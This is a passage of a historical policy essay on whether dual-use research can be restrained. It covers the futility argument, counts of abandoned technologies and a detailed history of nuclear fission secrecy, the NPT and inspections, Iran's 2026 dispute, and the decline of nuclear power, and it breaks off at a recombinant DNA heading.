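# Can Multi-Purpose Research Be Slowed or Stopped? The Record of Attempts to Restrain Dual-Use Fields

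## What dual use means and how to judge whether restraint worked

A technology or body of knowledge is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, often civilian and military ones. An aeroplane can carry passengers, for example, and an air force can use much the same machine to drop bombs. Since the late 1930s, scientists and governments have tried to hold back several dual-use fields, including nuclear physics, genetic engineering, research on dangerous microbes, cryptography and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In all of these fields, a rule strict enough to block the harmful work may also block work that people want.

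Dual use is a matter of degree, since almost anything useful can do some harm. Nuclear explosives are near one end of the scale. The United States once studied using them for large construction works, in Project Plowshare, but their obvious use is as weapons, as Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development*. Electricity, near the other end, is a general-purpose technology, which means that people use it across much of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Hospitals and weapons factories both run on it, and no government could deny it to armies in general without denying it to everyone else.

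Two properties largely determine where a technology falls on this scale. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's harmful or military use from its peaceful use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Both affect how hard it is to detect violations of a limit (the detection problem) and whether inspections would reveal unrelated military or commercial secrets (the disclosure problem).

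### What "stopping" a technology can mean

Restraint is a decision to delay or forgo research or technology that an actor could have pursued and had reason to want. Its results vary considerably, and people who speak of "stopping" a technology often fail to distinguish them.

The most complete result is permanent abandonment. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material over a target. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists the case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that people delayed or never built. Delay is a weaker result, though it can last for centuries, as it did in England when inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

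Redirection moves money and people to related work. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on applied computing, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. Research can also continue largely unchanged after a funder withdraws, because others pay for it instead. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg writes that private funders carried on and that some US states contributed their own money to keep the researchers from moving abroad.

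Secrecy lets the work continue among fewer people. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. These orders appear to have kept inventions from the public, and they reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones, even after officials lifted the orders.

Finally, a rule can limit use without restricting research. The United Nations' 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids its parties from using weapons designed to blind people. Laser research continued, and some developers turned to weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly circumvent the protocol.

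Restricting the use of a technology can also slow research on it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of three cases by the research group AI Impacts, describes how this happened with nuclear power. At first, each doubling of the world's total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation of construction and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. With fewer doublings and fewer small design experiments, builders learned more slowly how to make plants cheap and safe.

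Limits also differ in breadth. Field-wide restraint limits a whole area of research, whatever the purpose of the work. Targeted restraint, or steering, limits particular experiments, products or uses while the rest of the field continues. A moratorium is a temporary halt to defined work until rules or evidence are available, and it can be field-wide or targeted.

Closing a whole field sacrifices much more than restricting one dangerous line of research. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To suppress the discovery, a government would have to close every university physics department. Bostrom expects that even this would fail, because the expelled students would work out the secret and physicists abroad would find it independently. By contrast, discouraging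 real research on using lasers to enrich uranium would mean forgoing slightly cheaper nuclear energy while keeping an important barrier to making bombs. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is a "non-starter" and would itself be a catastrophe, but he finds limits on especially dangerous lines of work sensible. His position on such limits is closer to that of the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 urged people to relinquish the technologies that are too dangerous.

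### The argument that restraint is futile

Many people doubt that restraint can work on a valuable enough technology. They have two main reasons, which are easy to confuse.

In 2009 Bostrom formulated the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg's example is the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. Sandberg grants that the conjecture is false if taken literally, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and people will never build more than a few of them. The conjecture is about significant capabilities and has no time limit.

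The conjecture is a weak guide to policy because it sets no time limit. It is consistent with the gap of about 170 years between Babbage's design and the finished machine, but it would also be consistent with a gap of a thousand years. We can't infer from it that a ban will fail within thirty years. Bostrom similarly argues that even if every possible technology will arrive some day, it can matter a great deal when each arrives and whether the protective ones come before the destructive ones.

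Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a bolder version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans only postpone the result. Their company, Mechanize, works towards automating the whole economy, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

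Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor achieves little by abstaining. If Hall had put the work aside, the world would still have had the process within the year. But it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a limit that binds every laboratory able to do the work, because Hall and Héroult were under no common rule.

The other reason for doubt is that whoever holds back yields to a rival. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes this pattern among countries. When one adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. The same reasoning applies to companies and laboratories, where the rival who takes over may also be less careful. Unlike the completion conjecture, this argument concerns the near term, and it is harder to answer. Its strength depends on how large an advantage the technology gives and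 whether rivals can hold each other to an agreement, both of which vary from case to case.

Barnett and colleagues explain apparent counterexamples by the size of the advantage each technology offers. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. They also argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation of restraint proves little. They consider a technology with no substitute the true test, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it.

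Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replied that this position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always conclude that a technology nobody developed never offered a decisive advantage. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also cites societies that left useful knowledge unused. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, yet made no carts. The charge is only partly right, because we can test the claim by estimating a technology's advantage before looking at what became of it. Nuclear weapons are a fair test, and they support Barnett and colleagues less than they suggest.

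### Counting the technologies nobody built

By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have the weapons today. An ally's arsenal protected some of the states that stopped, which weakens the evidence, but these governments still gave up a capability that states are supposed to find irresistible.

The rest of Maas's survey is varied. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States dropped several schemes for missile defence in space. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but warns that many need much more analysis.

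Maas thinks that even a long list would understate the total. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, while a proposal that officials turned down becomes a footnote at most. Later observers may not realise that the option existed, and if they do, they tend to assume it would never have worked. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas extends the worry to older history with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall, higher than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down completely. Historians depend on the evidence that survives, and projects that never got past a committee leave the least.

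The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned technology as a case of restraint. Some of the cases on Maas's own list could lead to this mistake. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dropped because of their cost as well as worries about risk. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a taste for touring and the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the period would explain much of the decline without any cultural choice. Sandberg similarly notes that most countries banned human reproductive cloning, and that the bans seem to have held simply because hardly anyone wanted the technology.

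The two mistakes bias the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much, so counting cases cannot settle whether restraint works. That requires looking at the reasons for each decision. Maas accepts that these are often hard to recover, and finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure was decisive. Those few cases are still enough to refute the claim that this never happens.

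### A test, and four questions

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* supplies a stricter test. It defines a resisted temptation as a case in which an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value from pursuing a technology" but chose not to pursue it because of concern about harms that would not directly affect that actor. Such concerns include ethical objections, risks to other people who have no recourse, and risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. Human cloning fails the test because it offers too little value, and a nuclear aircraft fails to the extent that its sponsors could not justify the expense.

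The most striking case AI Impacts has studied may be the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Drug companies did not run one for Covid-19 until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at one to ten trillion dollars, along with 100,000 to a million lives. But most of that value would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna could have earned by moving faster, and therefore how tempted they were. AI Impacts treats this uncertainty about who stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

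The test also leaves out restraint motivated by self-protection. If two governments give up a weapon because each fears the other's, neither has resisted a temptation in this sense, but both have exercised restraint, and their agreement may last longer than one that rests on conscience. The test is best used to establish motive, since a case that passes is evidence that concern for others can outweigh a large gain. Cases that fail it may still show that a limit can hold.

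Judging whether a limit held and whether it was worth having requires knowing what it covered, who could enforce it, what benefits were lost because of it, and how long it delayed what it restricted.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can do the work cheaply and out of sight. A ban is also easier to enforce when the work depends on a material, machine or source of money that few suppliers control. For example, a 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. The law did not outlaw online gambling, but blocking payments was enough to prevent the growth of a market aimed at Americans, though some gamblers found ways round it.

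The benefits lost to restraint are easy to overlook because the people who would have gained seldom know it. Regulators have little reason to point out the loss because, as AI Impacts observes, they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

The last question is about counterfactual delay, which is how much later something happened than it would have without the restraint. Historians can look up when it happened, but they have to estimate when it would otherwise have happened from how close other groups were, or from what happened in places without the restraint.

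How long a rule stays in force is a poor substitute for that estimate. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades and may have delayed very little, while England went without sawmills for centuries with no ban. Secrecy around the first atomic bomb gives a rough idea of how long a delay can be. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the American project. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that it would have needed another year or two without them. So keeping every spy out would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb only until 1950 or 1951.

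## Nuclear fission: secrecy before the bomb, inspections after it

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. Each split releases energy and usually a few neutrons, uncharged particles that can split further nuclei. If every fission sets off at least one more, they form a chain reaction, which can be used to generate electricity or to make a bomb that can destroy a city. Physicists tried to keep the early results secret, and the US government then tried to keep the technology to itself. Since 1970 the main limit has been a treaty backed by inspections.

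### Szilard's campaign, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought a chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

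News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. When he asked for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and called that remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely result, while he himself thought they should take precautions as if the result were certain.

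On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was most likely to do the same experiments. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, and said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris and mentioned his own fission work but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

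The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. When the French report appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that no one had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and whether a chain reaction could work depended on that number.

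Szilard's friends then tried to organise a general agreement. Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on 31 March, proposing that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Niels Bohr doubted that the work could be kept secret, but went along with the plan.

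Joliot-Curie's group refused, and Weart lists several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The group thought industrial power was much nearer than bombs, and they needed to publish first to attract money for developing it. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already found the neutrons that mattered, so the secret seemed to be out. The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and on 7 April they sent *Nature* their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

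The estimate appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research began in both countries.

Weart judges that the plan came "within an inch of success". But success would probably have meant a delay of only months, because fission was public knowledge and two groups had detected the neutrons within weeks of each other. Only those two groups were then attempting the experiment, which is the best reason to think silence would have gained any time.

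### How the journals came to adopt secrecy

Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that the French and American groups had worked by "a kind of collaboration by publication" until September 1939. The outbreak of war persuaded physicists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission. Those in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing.

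Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to act. He suggested paying young physicists for the papers they could not publish, since scientists without a reputation lose more by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings told the scientists to censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work. He also used the paper as a threat, prompting Albert Einstein to tell the White House that it would be published unless someone stopped it. The committee then met again.

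In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not connected it with fission. A month later in Berlin, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested to the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

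Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter. By then Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was writing to journal editors on behalf of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the rest among a few researchers, promising to have them published later under their original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

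Breit had two advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. The danger was obvious because France was collapsing, and Breit needed only a few editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory. Breit's scheme limited only publication, so research continued, and the US government was soon paying for much more of it.

### Did secrecy mislead the German programme?

The strongest claim for this secrecy's benefits concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Two candidates are graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is rare and expensive. Physicists express absorption as an effective target area for each nucleus, measured here in millibarns, and a lower figure is better.

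In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but George Pegram, who headed the department, sided with Szilard, and the figure went unpublished. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. The Germans gave up on graphite and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A history of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory makes a similar claim, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes it in a proposal for classifying AI research.

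Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) undermine this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*. They translated the German reports and recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Bothe was wrong about pure carbon, which has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns, but right that the graphite he had was useless. Even with the corrected figures, the Siemens graphite had a cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite Fermi eventually used. Most of the difference came from boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can keep a reactor from working.

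With Fermi's number, the Germans would have known that impurities were to blame, but they learned most of this without him. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for carbon in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's February 1942 review of the programme acknowledged the boron and called purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved this problem with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and the highest production priority of the war.

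Publication in the spring of 1940 might still have prompted an earlier German search for cleaner material, though it is hard to see where Germany would have found hundreds of tons of it. A reactor would have been only the start of a bomb programme, and according to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, the German government gave up the idea of a bomb in 1942 because the industrial effort would have taken too many years. So the secrecy probably made little difference to Germany. It may have affected the British and Soviet programmes more, since both at first regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator, but Britain was on the side Szilard wanted to help.

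### State monopoly and the failure of the Baruch Plan

Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Army released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which explained the general science but withheld the engineering. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of nearly all the plants that made it. The act also created a category of information called restricted data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Lawyers describe such information as "born secret", because the law applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

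The Act came close to stopping all private work in the field, and it had serious drawbacks. American companies could not own a reactor until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain built its own and tested it in 1952, three years after the first Soviet test. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly to keep the number of nuclear states at nine and the weapons out of terrorists' hands. The difficulty of making the explosive material is a better explanation, since the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades.

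While Congress debated the law, American officials were considering how to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal argued that inspectors could not police nuclear plants that rival governments owned and operated. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safer activities to individual countries. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. His version added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,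 but the plan was never adopted.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholars' explanations for the plan's failure. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame growing hostility between the powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. The order of the steps supports Boudreaux's view, because the Soviet Union would have submitted to inspection and stopped work while the United States still had both the bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. A fairer sequence might have failed too, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and his spies had already supplied much of the design.

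### Why the same plants serve reactors and bombs

Policymakers who later tried to control nuclear technology accepted that many countries would have nuclear industries. They therefore had to deal with enrichment and reprocessing, two processes that can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90. To raise the proportion, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in thousands of centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and each machine passes gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them and how many times the gas goes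 through.

Low-enriched fuel is also much closer to bomb material than one would guess from the percentages. Engineers give uranium with a fraction $x$ of uranium-235 a value $V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The effort, called separative work, needed to turn $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste is $P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$. The table uses this formula for making 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste.

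| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Uranium that contains 1 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 141 kg | 0% |
| 4% | Power reactors | 25 kg | 66% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 5 kg | 90% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 1.7 kg | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1.1 kg | 100% |

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into removing the first hundred or so kilograms of uranium-238. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done about two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, legally and for a good civilian reason.

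Reprocessing provides the other explosive, plutonium. Inside any uranium reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days, as Turner predicted. The plutonium stays mixed with highly radioactive waste until a plant dissolves the used fuel in acid and chemically separates the plutonium. The owner can then blend it into new fuel or make a weapon. Plutonium from fuel that has spent years in a power reactor is awkward for weapons, though still usable. Removing the fuel after a few weeks or months yields plutonium better suited to weapons, so a reactor's refuelling schedule can be a clue to its purpose.

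### What inspectors measure and what the treaty allows

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the bargain became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading, neither of which was true in 1946.

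The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Safeguards are based on bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors start with the amount of material present at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount present at the end. They weigh containers, use radiation detectors to check enrichment, and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

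The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For separated material that could go into a weapon quickly, the agency aims to detect a loss within a month.

Bookkeeping works less well in large plants. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about 1 per cent of it plutonium, separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 per cent would then amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and frequent inspections reduce the problem but cannot remove it.

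Safeguards originally covered only the material governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work.

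The treaty is a targeted restraint that prohibits one product, the bomb, and leaves nearly all the research and machinery in place. A member may enrich uranium to any level and separate plutonium, provided it declares the material, accepts safeguards and has no weapons purpose. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe. A member may also withdraw material from ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine. It may leave the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

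### Why most weapons programmes ended

Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, of which 22 to 29 ended without a lasting arsenal. The count includes governments that only explored the idea, so fewer gave up a serious effort.

Security guarantees explain some of the decisions. West Germany and South Korea could both rely on American weapons, and South Korea began its own weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States also used threats, warning South Korea that the alliance was at risk and pressing it to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. In 1988 it forced Taiwan to shut down a research reactor after a senior scientist defected with evidence of weapons work. The United States both protected and coerced South Korea and Taiwan, and historians cannot easily say which mattered more.

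Coercion without protection has a worse record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its secret work on enrichment. That programme ended only after Iraq lost a war and inspectors dismantled it. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 after years of sanctions, but had made little progress with it.

Sweden is the best example of cost and norms stopping a country from building a bomb. It was outside NATO, had a capable nuclear industry and studied a bomb for two decades after 1945. Its armed forces came to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons, while an active movement, including women in the governing party, opposed it on moral grounds. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa went further and built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the apartheid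 government was preparing to give up power. It acted more for the sake of its own security and international position than out of concern for others.

More of these reversals seem to have happened because governments changed their view of security, usually under pressure from an ally, than because they objected on moral grounds. The effect of norms is harder to assess because they would work mainly on governments that never started a weapons programme. The treaty probably helped by giving each country some assurance that its neighbours were also abstaining. Argentina and Brazil, which had both kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, even set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other.

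### The treaty in 2026

Iran is now the hardest test of the inspections. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the bombing. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

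Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Its known enrichment plants are destroyed or badly damaged, but the IAEA cannot account for the enriched uranium. Just before the attacks, the agency estimated the stock at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The same report notes that attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026. Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that holding Iran responsible for the interruption in inspections is blaming the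 victim, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

The dispute also kept the treaty's five-yearly review conference from reaching agreement in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks on an eight-page text. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. It was the third conference in a row to end without agreement, and its president called the result "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) is less alarmed about the treaty as a whole and points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each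 time.

An Iranian departure would do more damage than a failed conference, which leaves every member's obligations as they were. North Korea is still the only country to have announced that it was leaving the treaty, but Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reports growing calls in Iran to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. The attacks also gave governments less reason to accept inspections, because inspections let others know where a country's plants are, and that knowledge may help someone to bomb them.

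### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The 1968 treaty promised its members cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which many experts then expected to be useful. The United States began Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop such explosions and carried out 27 tests. The largest crater, dug in Nevada in 1962, was nearly 400 metres across. Planners hoped to blast a harbour in Alaska and a new canal through Central America. Later they set off explosions under New Mexico and Colorado to release natural gas from low-permeability rock.

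The Soviet programme was larger, with about 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used them to create underground storage, survey deep rock with shock waves and put out fires at runaway gas wells.

A peaceful nuclear explosive is physically the same as a bomb, so an observer can tell them apart only by their stated purpose. In 1974, India tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Any ban on weapons tests that allowed such explosions would have let countries test weapons by calling the tests peaceful.

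Concern about tests, commercial failure and local opposition all helped to end the American programme. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it very difficult to blast canals and harbours. It still allowed contained underground explosions, and the gas experiments continued until 1973. The gas was slightly radioactive, no utility sold it, and the expected sales would not have repaid the investment. Alaskan villagers and biologists had already helped to defeat the harbour, and in 1974 Colorado's voters required a referendum before any further nuclear explosion in the state. Congress stopped the funding a few years later.

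Without pressure for a test ban, the Soviet Union might have continued its peaceful nuclear explosions for years, while the United States would probably have stopped anyway. Some Soviet uses worked well enough that ministries kept requesting them, and the public had little chance to object until the late 1980s. The explosions stopped as Mikhail Gorbachev pursued an end to testing. In the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, China asked for an exception for peaceful explosions but later dropped the request.

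### The slowdown of nuclear power

Nuclear power lost momentum in several rich countries even though none of them banned research on it. In the United States, the timing suggests that the decline began with slower growth in electricity demand, not with regulation, which is a common explanation. Electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until 1973 and by less than 3 per cent a year over the following decade. Utilities had ordered plants expecting faster growth. They cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. They also cancelled coal-fired plants, which nuclear regulation cannot explain. Reactor orders had already stopped by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which is often treated as the turning point.

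Regulation had more effect on the reactors that utilities did finish. Those completed in the 1980s often took more than ten years to build, about twice as long as plants from the early 1970s, and cost several times as much per kilowatt after adjusting for inflation. New safety rules, especially after the accident, forced builders to change designs during construction, and high interest rates then made each year of delay very expensive. Poor management and a lack of standard designs also contributed, and economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

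France built more than fifty reactors from the 1970s onwards, with one state-owned utility and a few standard designs. Its costs rose much less than those in the United States, and South Korea's fell. Both countries regulated safety, so strict rules alone do not make nuclear power unaffordable. The comparison is limited, though, because neither country had as much cheap coal and gas as the United States, and both governments wanted the plants for energy security.

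In a few countries the decision to give up nuclear power was plainly political. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a completed reactor. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three working reactors in April 2023. The owners would otherwise have sold electricity from these reactors, so these cases are much clearer examples of restraint than the American cancellations.

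The US government did restrain one part of the industry because of its link to weapons. After India's test, President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in 1977, hoping other countries would follow, but Britain, France and Japan continued. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. For decades afterward, no American company resumed commercial reprocessing because fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled fuel, so the ban itself probably delayed very little.

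## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that ended in safety rules, 1974 to 1982

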